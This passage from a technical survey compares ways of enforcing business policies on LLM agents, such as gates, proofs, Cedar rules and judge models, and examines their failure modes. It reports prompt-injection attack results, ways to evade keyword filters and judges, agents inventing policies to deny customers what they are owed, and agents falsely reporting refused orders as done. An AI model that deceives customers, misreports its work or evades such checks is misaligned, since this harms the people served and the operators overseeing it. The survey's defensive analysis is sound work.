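For AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues compiled the one-page policies they had written for its four environments.

| | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed without attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

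Most of these rules depend on whether the user named the target of an action, such as the recipient of a payment or a message. That works in banking, where users usually name the payee or have paid them before. In Slack, ordinary tasks involve opening a link that a colleague posted or writing to a channel the agent has just found, and the gate cannot distinguish these targets from an attacker's. An agent that completes only one task in seven is not useful as an assistant, even if it is secure.

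Part of the Slack loss came from a repair to one compiled rule. The rule read an argument called "recipient", which most of the tools it guarded do not have, so it never blocked anything on those tools. With that fault, 14.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks. NOMOS detected the mismatch and substituted a condition that worked on all of the tools but covered more than the original clause.

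The zero for banking also needs qualifying. In 8 of 288 attack cases, the injected text got the agent to send money to someone the user had paid before. The policy permits such payments, and the benchmark does not count them as successful attacks. Yu and colleagues also point out a weakness that AgentDojo cannot test. An attacker could send the user a small unsolicited payment, appear in the transaction history, and so become an approved recipient.

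They also reran Progent on the same banking tasks with the same agent model. Progent has a language model write a new policy for each user request.

| | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 successful attacks on Progent happened in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't give the account number. A policy derived from such a request cannot specify the recipient, so it allows payment to the attacker's account. NOMOS blocks that payment, but when the account number appears only in the bill, it also blocks the real one.

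The comparison probably makes NOMOS look better than it is. Progent had to write its policies with gemma-4-26B, a much smaller model than the GPT-4o its developers used. Yu and colleagues had also revised their own banking policy after seeing its first version obstruct ordinary tasks. With only 16 user tasks, the difference between the two systems when there is no attack is not statistically significant.

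### Checking rules with generated tests

Other teams let the model write code or logical formulas instead of choosing from a list, which lets it express more but also make more kinds of mistakes. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, IBM's system for generating guards in Python. A model first assigns each policy statement to the tools it concerns and writes example requests that comply with or violate it. The examples become tests, and the model rewrites the guard until the guard passes them or the allowed attempts run out.

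On 61 separate tests that the researchers wrote by hand, the best guards passed 82% on average when people had assigned the statements to tools, and 75% when a model had done that too. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer requests something forbidden, average success rose from 45.0% to 68.5%. But those tasks reward refusal, so they don't measure how often the guards block legitimate requests.

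Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, later ran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks. ToolGuard raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.52 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.72 to 0.58. On the tasks that required a change to the data, Sonnet's pass^4 fell from 0.50 to 0.19 because the guards blocked too many permitted changes. Kang and colleagues were testing a competitor, and they describe its guards as unable to read the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among a guard's inputs, so the full design might do better.

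Passing the generated tests shows only that a guard runs and handles the examples according to the model's interpretation of the policy. If the model misreads the policy as forbidding payment requests while a bill is overdue, it will write a test that requires a refusal, and a guard that wrongly refuses these requests will pass. ToolGuard therefore lets a domain expert review the statements and examples before it generates the code.

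### What a proof covers

Google's VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe, adds a mathematical proof. A model writes a Python function that decides about actions, and also a set of formal constraints on it. After a round of generated tests, a program called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

It means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function $p$ runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. The proof, unlike a test, covers every input that satisfies $C_{\text{pre}}$.

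VeriGuard reduced average attack success on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, to zero from between 50% and 64%, depending on the model. But the benchmark is too easy to show what the proof contributes. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one by one, attack success reached zero before they added the proof. A language model that judged each action against the policy also reduced attack success to zero, though it usually interfered more with the agent's real tasks than VeriGuard did.

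A model writes the constraints and can get them wrong, so the user has to check that they express what was intended. For example, proving that the code follows the inverted telecom rule would only show that it reliably refuses legitimate payment requests.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, prove that their checking program, which decides whether to allow each tool call, follows the formal definition of its policy language. They use Lean, a language for writing programs together with machine-checked proofs. A model drafted the rules for the three τ²-bench domains, and people reviewed and corrected them to produce a final set of 45. Without the checking program, small Qwen agents executed at least 33 calls that these rules forbid, and with it they executed none. Sankar and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to the reviewed rules, so its value to the airline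 depends on the review.

### Cedar's analyser and the problem of blocking everything

Amazon's policy language Cedar comes with tools for finding faulty rules. One is a validator, which checks that every entity, attribute and action in a rule is consistent with a schema (*AutoCedar*, 2026). According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during a decision. Without this check, a prohibition that reads a misspelled attribute would therefore not block anything.

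*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a model to translate agent instructions and policies into Cedar. One critic, an ordinary program, checks the output for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second critic, a language model, judges whether the rules match the original text, but it can make mistakes.

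Mondl and colleagues tested the result on recorded runs of an agent that handles medical records, using a synthetic policy with 88 rules, 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand. In three sets of non-adversarial runs, the Cedar rules blocked 89 of 89, 79 of 84, and 85 of 86 runs that tried to write data. Mondl and colleagues interpret this as broader coverage of the policy, and some of it surely is, but a single rule that blocked every write would have blocked all of these runs.

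The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. A live agent could do both after a refusal, but a recorded one can't, so the experiment doesn't establish whether an agent could still do its job under these rules. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage rather than usefulness.

### The missing "only"

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translated the airline policy into logical formulas for Z3, an SMT solver. Before each tool call, the solver checks whether the policy, the known facts and the permission for that call can all be true together. If it finds that they can, the call goes ahead.

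Their first attempt, in which a model wrote the formulas directly, failed on syntax errors and undefined symbols. Feeding the solver's error messages back to the model fixed the syntax but left out many essential rules. An automated reasoning tool from AWS then produced about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover around 95% of the policy. Its cancellation rule was, in effect,

$$\text{booked within 24 hours} \Rightarrow \text{may cancel}$$

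This is true, but it does not forbid anything. For a booking made last week, the solver can still assume that cancellation is allowed, so it approves the call. People who read the policy understand that the listed grounds are the only ones. The formula has to state it:

$$\text{may cancel} \Rightarrow \text{within 24 hours} \lor \text{airline cancelled} \lor \text{business} \lor \text{insured reason}$$

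Both formulas are valid logic and use the right names, so a check of syntax or consistency would accept either. Winston and colleagues found such gaps by manual review and by running the benchmark, then corrected them. With the final formulas, invalid calls fell from about half to 29% of all calls that write data, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Since they repaired the rules using the same benchmark they reported results on, a new set of customers might well expose more gaps.

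### Comparing a rule with its clause

| Check | Can the rule function? | Does it mean what the clause means? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with tool schemas (NOMOS) | Yes, for known faults in single rules | No |
| Replay of old conversations (NOMOS) | Partly | Only if the rule refuses nearly all legitimate calls |
| Generated tests (ToolGuard) | Yes, for the tested cases | Only if the model's examples are right |
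| Program proof (VeriGuard) | Yes, relative to the constraints | No, people must check the constraints |
| Validator and analysis (Cedar) | Yes, for names, contradictions and rules without effect | No |
| Solver (Winston and colleagues) | Partly, by exposing errors in the formulas | No, people must review them |

Translating a rule back into ordinary language allows a more direct comparison with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses this method, called back-translation, for rules about who may access what. It counts the output for a sentence as faithful if every extracted rule matches the sentence's meaning. Checking 1,148 rules from 714 sentences took only about three minutes. But a check that starts from the extracted rules cannot find a clause that produced no rule, such as the retail clause about refunds. ToolGuard's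 review screen helps by highlighting the parts of the policy that no tool's rules cover yet.

In PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues use a second language model instead of relying on compiled rules. Before each call that would change data, this model reads the policy, a generated checklist and the whole conversation, then either allows the call or tells the agent what is missing. They argue that formal checks run after a policy is translated into rules cannot establish that the translation was faithful. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.58 for GPT-5.4, from 0.72 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.48 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On retail and telecom, the gain was only about one point.

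Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as dependent on the conversation or on earlier tool results. Code can still enforce some of these, since a gate can record which lookups have happened and whether the customer said "yes". But the count is a good reason not to check only a call's arguments. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a simpler version of the verifier, the agent failed all 104 runs in which it was supposed to change something.

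But in a reimplementation by Yu and colleagues, conversations took 74% longer with the verifier than with the compiled gate, with no significant difference in task success. Mistakes in a compiled rule are also easier to find and correct, because they repeat.

For a policy the size of the airline's, the most practical way to check that the rules match its meaning may be to have an employee read them. NOMOS produced ten rules, each with its source sentence, and reading them would take a few minutes. An employee who knows the business could probably spot the basic economy mistake, but would also have to read the code behind the predicates, because a name like cancellation_ineligible doesn't show which cancellations are blocked.

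## What goes wrong where the specification hands over to the model?

Even when every rule matches the policy, the model still has to interpret the customer's request, fill in the tool call and write the reply. Suppose a customer writes to an airline, "Please move my Denver flight to Friday. Your colleague said there's no fee." The agent must work out which booking the customer means, write a call with a flight number and a payment method, and then explain the result. A gate checks the call but has little control over the interpretation before it or the explanation after it.

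### Misread requests

A gate that tracks a task's progress must identify which step a message refers to. In the procurement test by Zhang and colleagues, a component called the matcher does this with one extra call to the agent's own model. Code then looks up that step's status and instructs the agent accordingly.

The main experiment used template wordings, which are easy to match. For a harder test, Zhang and colleagues had a different model reword the requests and reran 64 episodes with Qwen3-235B. The table shows the share of episodes without a mistake.

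| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Checklist | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Instruction | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Enforcement | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the enforcement condition, the matcher identified the right step for 1,187 of 1,216 messages (about 97.6%). Nearly all its errors came from one family of rewordings, in which "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher mistook this for a neighbouring equipment step. If that step was finished, the code looked up its record, as designed, and reported to the agent that the work was already done, so the agent never placed the order the user wanted. The same model understood the reworded request when given only the transcript, so the mistake came from the added component.

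A small error rate did this much damage because each episode contains 19 such messages, and a single mistake fails it. If misreadings were independent, the share of episodes without any would be

$$0.976^{19} \approx 0.63$$

The observed 0.78 is higher, probably because the errors clustered in episodes containing the awkward phrase. An airline conversation usually has fewer than 19 requests, but real customers' wording probably varies more than a model's paraphrases.

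Some messages fit two steps equally well. Zhang and colleagues inserted 111 requests that named two available steps without saying which one the user wanted, so the agent should have asked. The matcher rightly picked neither, and the agent got no instruction. In 32 cases the agent placed an order anyway, and the gate allowed it because both steps were eligible. When the agent had only the transcript, it placed an order in 31 cases. The airline's gate would likewise permit a change to either of two Denver bookings.

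The obvious remedy is for the software to show users how it understood their request, and to ask them what they meant when nothing matches. The airline's agent could name the booking and its date before searching for flights. This adds a message, and some customers will say yes without reading it. The same remedy would have helped the student whose question Genie's parser turned into a support ticket.

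A stricter gate can refuse every action except the one the user requested. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their test with real tools, Qwen3.6-35B often carried out the prerequisites unasked when a user requested a blocked step. The stricter gate raised success from 0.88 to 0.96. But it relies even more on the matcher, because if the matcher misreads the request, the gate now refuses the right action.

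### False values in valid calls

Once the agent has the right booking, it still has to fill in the tool call's arguments. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts errors in tool calls by where software can detect them. A schema catches malformed calls, but it misses arguments meant for another tool and invented flight numbers if they fit the schema.

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, measured how often a model invents such values. An agent running Qwen3-32B used twelve analysis tools to answer 72 routine questions about five simulated factories and a warehouse. The questions described equipment in ordinary language, such as "the bonding station", and the agent had to supply the identifier. When the tools accepted any text, the agent invented an identifier in 31 calls, or 43%. When the schema listed the valid identifiers, the agent invented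 none.

During the development of these tools, the agent searched for problems at station "BOND-1", but the bonding station's identifier was S4. The search found no records, so the agent reported that bonding quality was excellent, although that station had the most defect reports on the line that week. In the experiment, according to Chethan, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results that the agent misread in this way, but the table in the paper seems to count those 27 cases separately.

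The 43% comes from testing one fairly small model against the weakest possible baseline, a field with no constraints. Chethan, who works for Siemens, attached more information to each identifier, such as the possible faults at that station, but expects that a plain list would have prevented most of the errors. Writing the full specification took four to eight hours per industry, plus one to three days of research.

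An airline can't list every reservation in a schema. But once the agent has identified the customer, software could build a schema that lists only that customer's bookings. This would prevent the agent from choosing invented bookings or other customers' bookings, but each conversation would need a new schema. The agent could still choose the wrong booking if, for example, the customer had two trips to Denver.

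Broader measurements also show that models produce valid output more reliably than correct values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. For three models tested with and without an enforced schema, enforcement changed value accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested function calls and found that an enforced schema changed accuracy by 0.0 points for models whose calls were already well-formed.

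Agents also tend not to notice when they pass a tool the wrong argument. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that wrong arguments mostly lowered task success by more than 12%, while choosing the wrong tool lowered it by less than 8%. Agents could often recognise that they had chosen the wrong tool and switch, but after a wrong argument they usually accepted the result and carried on. Larger models were barely better at recovering from wrong arguments. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

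### Accepting only values with a source

A stronger remedy is to accept a value only if it appears in a tool result or in the customer's messages. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, similarly defines hallucination as information with no source in the tool results, the user's words, the agent's instructions or the system context.

A source check has to specify which source counts for each argument. Only the customer can say that they want to fly on Friday, but the agent has to check the airline's records to learn whether the fare carries a fee or whether an employee waived it. If the agent copies "no fee" from the customer's message into a call, the value has a source but may still be false.

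*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict version in which the customer's statements never count as facts. Code copies each successful result from a read-only tool into a typed record, the ledger. The agent sees the ledger before every reply, and hand-written predicates check proposed changes against it. One requires that a new flight appeared in an earlier search, which blocks invented flight numbers. Results from tools that change data don't enter the ledger either, so the agent has to read a booking again after changing it.

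For three open models, pass^4 rose by an average of 5.6 to 8.3 points across four customer service domains. However, average success in telecom fell by 4 to 14 points for all three, possibly because telecom customers change settings on their own phones and the ledger stays out of date until the agent checks again.

Wrong arguments accounted for 20.4% of the remaining failures, and for 33.9% in the airline domain. A predicate can confirm that a flight came from a search result but not that it is the one the customer chose. Some correct values also never appear verbatim. The agent has to work out which date "Friday" means, and a check that required an exact match would block the right date.

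Other facts can come only from the customer. The airline permits cancellation if the customer's insurance covers the reason, but the booking doesn't record whether the customer is ill. The airline can take the customer's word for it, which invites lies, or demand a certificate, which delays honest customers.

Free-text fields are even harder to check. Suppose the agent writes in a complaint form's summary field that the customer agreed to give up a refund. The summary is valid text and may even use the customer's own words. Code cannot check whether it matches what the customer meant, and an LLM judge may get this wrong. The safest design records the customer's agreement in a separate field that they confirm, and bases no important decision on the summary.

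Source checks also need maintenance. Uddin and colleagues had to specify where each tool's results belong in the ledger and write 28 predicates for three of the domains. They acknowledge that this effort may not be worthwhile for simple tasks, where the transcript alone works well enough.

### What the agent tells the customer

A gate on tools doesn't check the agent's messages. In an airline conversation analysed in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), the agent offered a customer flight HAT385 from Charlotte to Phoenix for an extra $20, without having searched for flights. It also offered to cancel a booking, against policy, and to add a $100 certificate. The conversation ended before the agent could cancel anything, so the database was correct and the run scored full marks on the benchmark.

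A company may have to pay for such statements. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the discount, and the airline refused.

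In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, the tribunal ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

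The Air Canada ruling doesn't establish that a language model invented a policy, though people often cite the case as an example of this. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the false answer may have come from an outdated script. Either way, a gate on tools would not have helped, because the chatbot only had to answer a question.

The case of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, is clearer. In April 2025, users found that switching devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that a support agent called "Sam" told them by email that this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a bot. Users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael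 Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

### Scripting and checking replies

The most direct way to control such statements is to write them in advance. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes a toolkit that sits between the user and the model and follows scripts in a language called Colang. A script for Moffatt's question could look like this:

```
define user ask about late bereavement claim
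  "Can I get the bereavement fare after my trip?"
  "I already flew to a funeral. Can I claim money back?"
```

define bot explain bereavement rule
  "We can't apply bereavement fares after you have travelled."

define flow
  user ask about late bereavement claim
  bot explain bereavement rule
```

*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) explains how the toolkit handles a message. The toolkit converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar examples in the scripts. A language model uses these examples to write a short label for the message, such as "ask about late bereavement claim". The toolkit then looks for a flow that specifies the next step. If no flow fits, the model proposes a step based on similar flows. If the developer has written text for the reply, the toolkit sends it. Otherwise, the model writes the reply.

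The control therefore covers only what the scripts cover. Nobody at Cursor would have scripted a reply about a login policy that didn't exist, so a question about logouts would probably have matched no flow and gone to the model. The developer can send unmatched questions to staff instead, but this adds to their work. A question can also be mislabelled, so that the customer gets an approved answer to a different question. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) criticises the toolkit for relying on model calls to make its decisions and for not limiting the cost of a request.

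Few recent studies seem to test scripted replies on current agents. More check what an agent or employee has already said. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes Walker, a checking agent based on GPT-5.2, which splits customer support operators' replies into individual factual claims and compares each one with the company's documents and recorded tool results. Of 8,680 claims, about 1,130 lacked full support because the evidence about the customer was missing, incomplete or ambiguous. Some of these may well have been true, so a filter that blocked every unsupported claim would also block correct answers. Walker is designed to miss fewer problems even if it raises more false alarms, so someone has to review what it flags.

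Having the right facts doesn't guarantee an honest reply either. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents in cases where the customer was owed something, such as a refund. Each model first had to show, by answering a neutral question, that it knew what the customer was owed. It then handled the case under a private instruction that favoured the company's interests but didn't mention lying.

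The models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases on average. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half. In every domain except debt collection, 82–96% of the lies involved an invented policy, although this count includes lies from a separate test in which the agents were told to deceive. Simulated customers who started out suspicious noticed 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, while trusting customers noticed 32%.

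Each of these cases ended with a tool call that settled whether the customer got what they were owed. A gate could compare that call with the record and block a wrongful denial, but it would not stop the agent from inventing a policy beforehand. An operator could have code generate statements about fees, refunds and eligibility from the record and leave the model to write the rest. As with Rasa's templates, the replies would sound stiffer, and an engineer would have to update the text whenever the policy changed.

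Some rules require the agent to say something, as in Kang and colleagues' example of offering insurance and getting an answer before booking. The arguments of the booking call can't show whether this happened, because "no insurance" looks the same whether the customer declined it or never heard about it. Code could send the offer and store the answer, but this would add another fixed step to the conversation.

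### What happens after a refusal

When a gate refuses a call, the model has to choose its next action. In task 39 of the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly made calls that the gates refused, never found a permitted plan, and failed all five runs.

Agents can also give up too soon. Uddin and colleagues found that 70.3% of LedgerAgent's failures involved a required action that the agent never took. In retail, the agent often agreed to change several items, reached a payment or eligibility limit, and transferred the customer to a human. The policy would have let it change the payment method or carry out part of the request.

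A refusal should therefore make clear whether another attempt can succeed. LedgerAgent's gate has two kinds of refusal. "Revise" tells the agent which condition the call broke, so it can correct the call. "Block" means the action itself is not allowed. In one test, a customer demanded a refund for an uninsured basic economy booking and said they would not accept "no". The gate blocked the cancellation and listed the unmet conditions. The agent explained the rule and passed the customer to a supervisor without trying again.

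The developer has to decide in advance which refusals are final, and wrongly marking one as final ends a legitimate request. Limiting the number of attempts is simpler and stops endless loops, but the operator's staff then have to help customers who reach the limit. This takes more staff time if the gate often makes mistakes.

A worse outcome is that the agent reports refused work as done. In the procurement test, the agent places an order by writing a code in its reply to the user. At first, the gate reported a refusal to the agent only on the next turn, after the user had read the reply. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 replies with a refused order read as if the order had gone through. Zhang and colleagues then had the gate report the refusal immediately, so that the agent could rewrite its reply before the user saw it. After this change, none of the 89 replies with a refused order was misleading,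 and task success stayed about the same.

The immediate notice requires one more model call per refusal and adds a short delay. In an ordinary tool loop, the model receives the error before it writes to the customer, so this failure should be rarer. It could still occur if the agent sends a message together with the call, or if the booking system queues changes and rejects some later. The booking system can also issue the confirmation number itself, so customers can check what the agent told them.

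### Shells, browsers and other broad tools

Some agents have a tool that can do almost anything, such as a browser or a shell, which runs any command on a computer. A shell tool typically has one important argument, the command, which the schema defines as text. Any command is valid text, so the schema excludes almost nothing.

A rule that searches the command for forbidden words is easy to evade, even by accident. Suppose the airline's computers have a command called cancel_booking. These two inputs could do the same thing:

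```bash
cancel_booking QX7P2M

action=cancel
booking=$(tail -n 1 today.txt)
${action}_booking "$booking"
```

The second version assembles the command's name from two parts and takes the booking number from the last line of a file. A search for "cancel_booking" would miss the command, and no rule could identify the booking without the file's contents. A policy engine can try to analyse the program, but computer scientists have proved that no method can predict what every possible program will do. The engine must therefore either refuse some harmless programs or allow some harmful ones.

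An agent using a browser may act by clicking at screen coordinates. A click at the same coordinates can close an advertisement on one page and confirm a cancellation on another, so applying a rule requires interpreting the page as well as the call. That often requires another model, and the page may change between the check and the click.

The simplest response is to replace the broad tool with narrow ones. An agent that only handles bookings doesn't need a shell. But developers have to build and maintain each narrow tool, and the agent can do only what they anticipated. That limit would make a coding assistant or research agent much less useful.

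When a broad tool is necessary, the operator can restrict its effects with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. If the shell has only a read-only account for the booking database, it can't cancel a flight, however the agent writes the command. Any change then has to go through a narrow tool with a gate.

Sandboxes are coarse, however. An agent allowed to write to the bookings table can make forbidden changes as well as permitted ones, and the operating system has no record of whether the customer agreed. The operator can add finer rules to the database, such as a check that rejects new flights on a basic economy booking. Each restriction takes work to set up, and one that is too strict will block legitimate programs, often with an error message that doesn't tell the agent which rule it broke.

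## What do enterprises deploy, and what does it cost them?

Companies no longer have to build these checks themselves. Amazon, Google and Salesforce all include some kind of specification layer in their platforms for building agents, and Amazon's policy language, Cedar, is open source. The products differ mainly in which facts a rule can use and whether the same call always gets the same answer.

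### Amazon's Cedar rules

Amazon's policy feature for its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The feature checks an agent's tool calls in a gateway, a server that passes them on to the tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and that a prohibition overrides any permission. The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always forbid, so the model doesn't try to use them. It can't control tools that the agent's code calls directly.

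Engineers can write the rules in Cedar, or staff can describe them in English and have a model translate them. Cedar's validator and analyser then check the rules for faults. AWS claims these checks make the translation significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

The airline could use this feature to cap refunds, but not to enforce its basic economy rule. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can use only the caller's identity and the arguments of the call. The flight-change tool's cabin argument specifies the cabin the customer wants, and the gateway cannot look up the customer's current cabin. Adding an argument for the current cabin wouldn't help much, because the model would supply its value.

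One of AWS's own examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the model's tool call. If the model gets the date wrong or uses a false one from a customer, the rule can allow a refund it should block. To prevent this, the refund tool would have to check the date again. The caller's identity is more trustworthy because it comes from a login token that the model cannot change.

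Some Cedar rules can now give different decisions for identical requests, because a rule can include a score from a model that detects violent content, attacks or personal data. These rules are an exception to AWS's claim that Cedar always gives identical requests the same decision. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, sent the same threat in Japanese four times, and the gateway blocked it three times. When the gateway refused a request, the error message named the responsible rule.

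### Google's judge model

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, use a language model as a judge to decide whether to allow each tool call. The gateway intercepts the main model's response before it reaches the agent, and the judge compares any proposed tool call with the company's rules and the user's request. If the judge rejects the call, the agent receives a denial with a reason it can pass on to the user, according to Google Cloud's *Overview*.

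*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which legal or compliance staff write the rules in plain language. Google does not translate the rules into a formal language. In its example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, so the judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. If a document contains hidden instructions to delete draft forecasts, the judge blocks the agent from following them because the user never asked for the deletion.

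The judge reads the conversation, so it could probably apply the basic economy rule once the agent has opened the booking. But it also reads the user's claims, which may be false. In an example from Google Cloud's advice on writing rules, an agent may not start a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The judge blocks the campaign until the user writes that their manager has approved the $50,000 budget, then allows it without anyone checking with the manager. An airline rule that allowed exceptions approved by staff would have the same problem if the judge accepted the customer's claim of approval.

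Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec, warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary" and recommends testing the rules before enforcing them and keeping other controls in place.

### Salesforce's Agent Script and self-hosted Cedar

Salesforce puts the rules inside the agent's own program, which is written in Agent Script. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, the language mixes logic instructions, which run the same way every time, with prompts that a model interprets. *Get Started with Agent Script* describes a visual editor with blocks and a script view for advanced users.

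Agent Script is closer to a state machine than to a gate. The author writes the conditions under which the script runs an action and what happens when they aren't met. The airline's script could fetch the booking and check the cabin before making the flight-change action available. Any rule the author leaves in a prompt is still only an instruction, and Salesforce calls the choice between script and prompt "one of the core design decisions".

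A company can also run Cedar itself. It then has to write the code that calls the engine and acts on the verdict, but it can supply any facts it likes. The airline's rule could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Airline::Action::"update_reservation_flights",
  resource is Airline::Booking
)
when {
  resource.cabin == "basic_economy" &&
  context.flights_differ
};
```

Before each decision, the airline's code would load the booking from the database and compare its flights with those in the call. The model supplies neither the booking details nor the result of the comparison, and a customer can still change the cabin while keeping the same flights. That code needs as much testing as the rule, since an error in the comparison would make a correct rule give the wrong verdict.

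| | Amazon | Google | Salesforce | Self-hosted Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check sits | Between the agent and its tools | Between the model and the agent | In the agent's script | Wherever the company's code calls it |
| Who writes the rule | Engineers, or staff whose English a model translates | Legal, compliance or other staff, in English | Staff in a visual editor, or developers | Engineers |
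| Same verdict every time? | Yes, unless the rule uses a model's score | No | Yes for logic, no for prompts | Yes |
| After a refusal | The agent gets an error | The agent gets a denial with a reason | The script takes another branch | The company's code decides |

### What companies had in production

The best independent evidence on practice is *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 detailed case studies. It found that companies mostly kept their agents simple. Sixty-eight percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and most of those in the case studies followed workflows that developers had largely fixed in advance. For 74% of the agents, evaluation relied mainly on people.

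Companies seem to have controlled their agents mainly by giving them short tasks and having staff check the results. The survey can't show how many companies now use a commercial policy engine, because at the time Amazon's was still in preview and Google's did not exist. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not be typical.

There is even less independent evidence on whether the commercial products prevent violations. Consultants at the Japanese company Classmethod, including Jinno, tested Amazon's feature on a handful of requests, but they did not measure how many mistakes it prevents in a working business. The controlled experiments on gates used research systems, and their results may not apply to an engine that cannot look up a booking.

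### Extra model calls and slower replies

In a sample log entry from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a judge used 1,859 tokens to approve one refund, 1,816 of them input. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the approval would cost about a fifth of a cent.

Long conversations cost more per check, because the judge reads the conversation history each time. Suppose the first check uses 1,859 tokens and each later one has another 500 tokens of history to read. The total for $n$ checks is

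$$1859\,n + 500 \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which gives about 41,000 tokens for 10 checks and 132,000 for 20, or 4 and 13 cents at the same price. This is still cheap for a conversation that replaces a phone call, but it adds up for an agent that makes hundreds of calls per task.

The delay may matter more to customers. Google's engine can't check responses that are streamed to the user as the model writes them, so the agent has to wait for the complete response and then for the judge. An ordinary Cedar rule needs no model call, so it should add hardly any delay.

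### Refused customers

Both Amazon and Google let a company test rules on real traffic without blocking anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a counter for each rule that shows how many decisions the rule would have changed. According to AWS, if the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule will not block current traffic.

A zero is weaker evidence than it sounds if the affected requests are rare. If one request in 5,000 is a legitimate one that the rule would block, the chance that none turns up among 1,000 requests is

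$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.82$$

A count of refused calls above zero also needs interpretation, because it includes both violations and calls the rule blocked by mistake. The crude basic economy rule that blocks every use of the flight-change tool would produce a high count, and someone would have to read the refused calls to find that some were permitted cabin upgrades.

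Jinno ran into a more basic kind of over-blocking when one rule against violent content covered two models, one hosted by Amazon and one by Microsoft. AWS accepted the rule, but the gateway refused every request to Microsoft's model, even harmless ones, because it couldn't find the field it was supposed to check. Splitting the rule in two solved the problem. Because the engine had failed closed, a company that had skipped the trial period would have cut off that model for all its users.

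### Rules that go stale

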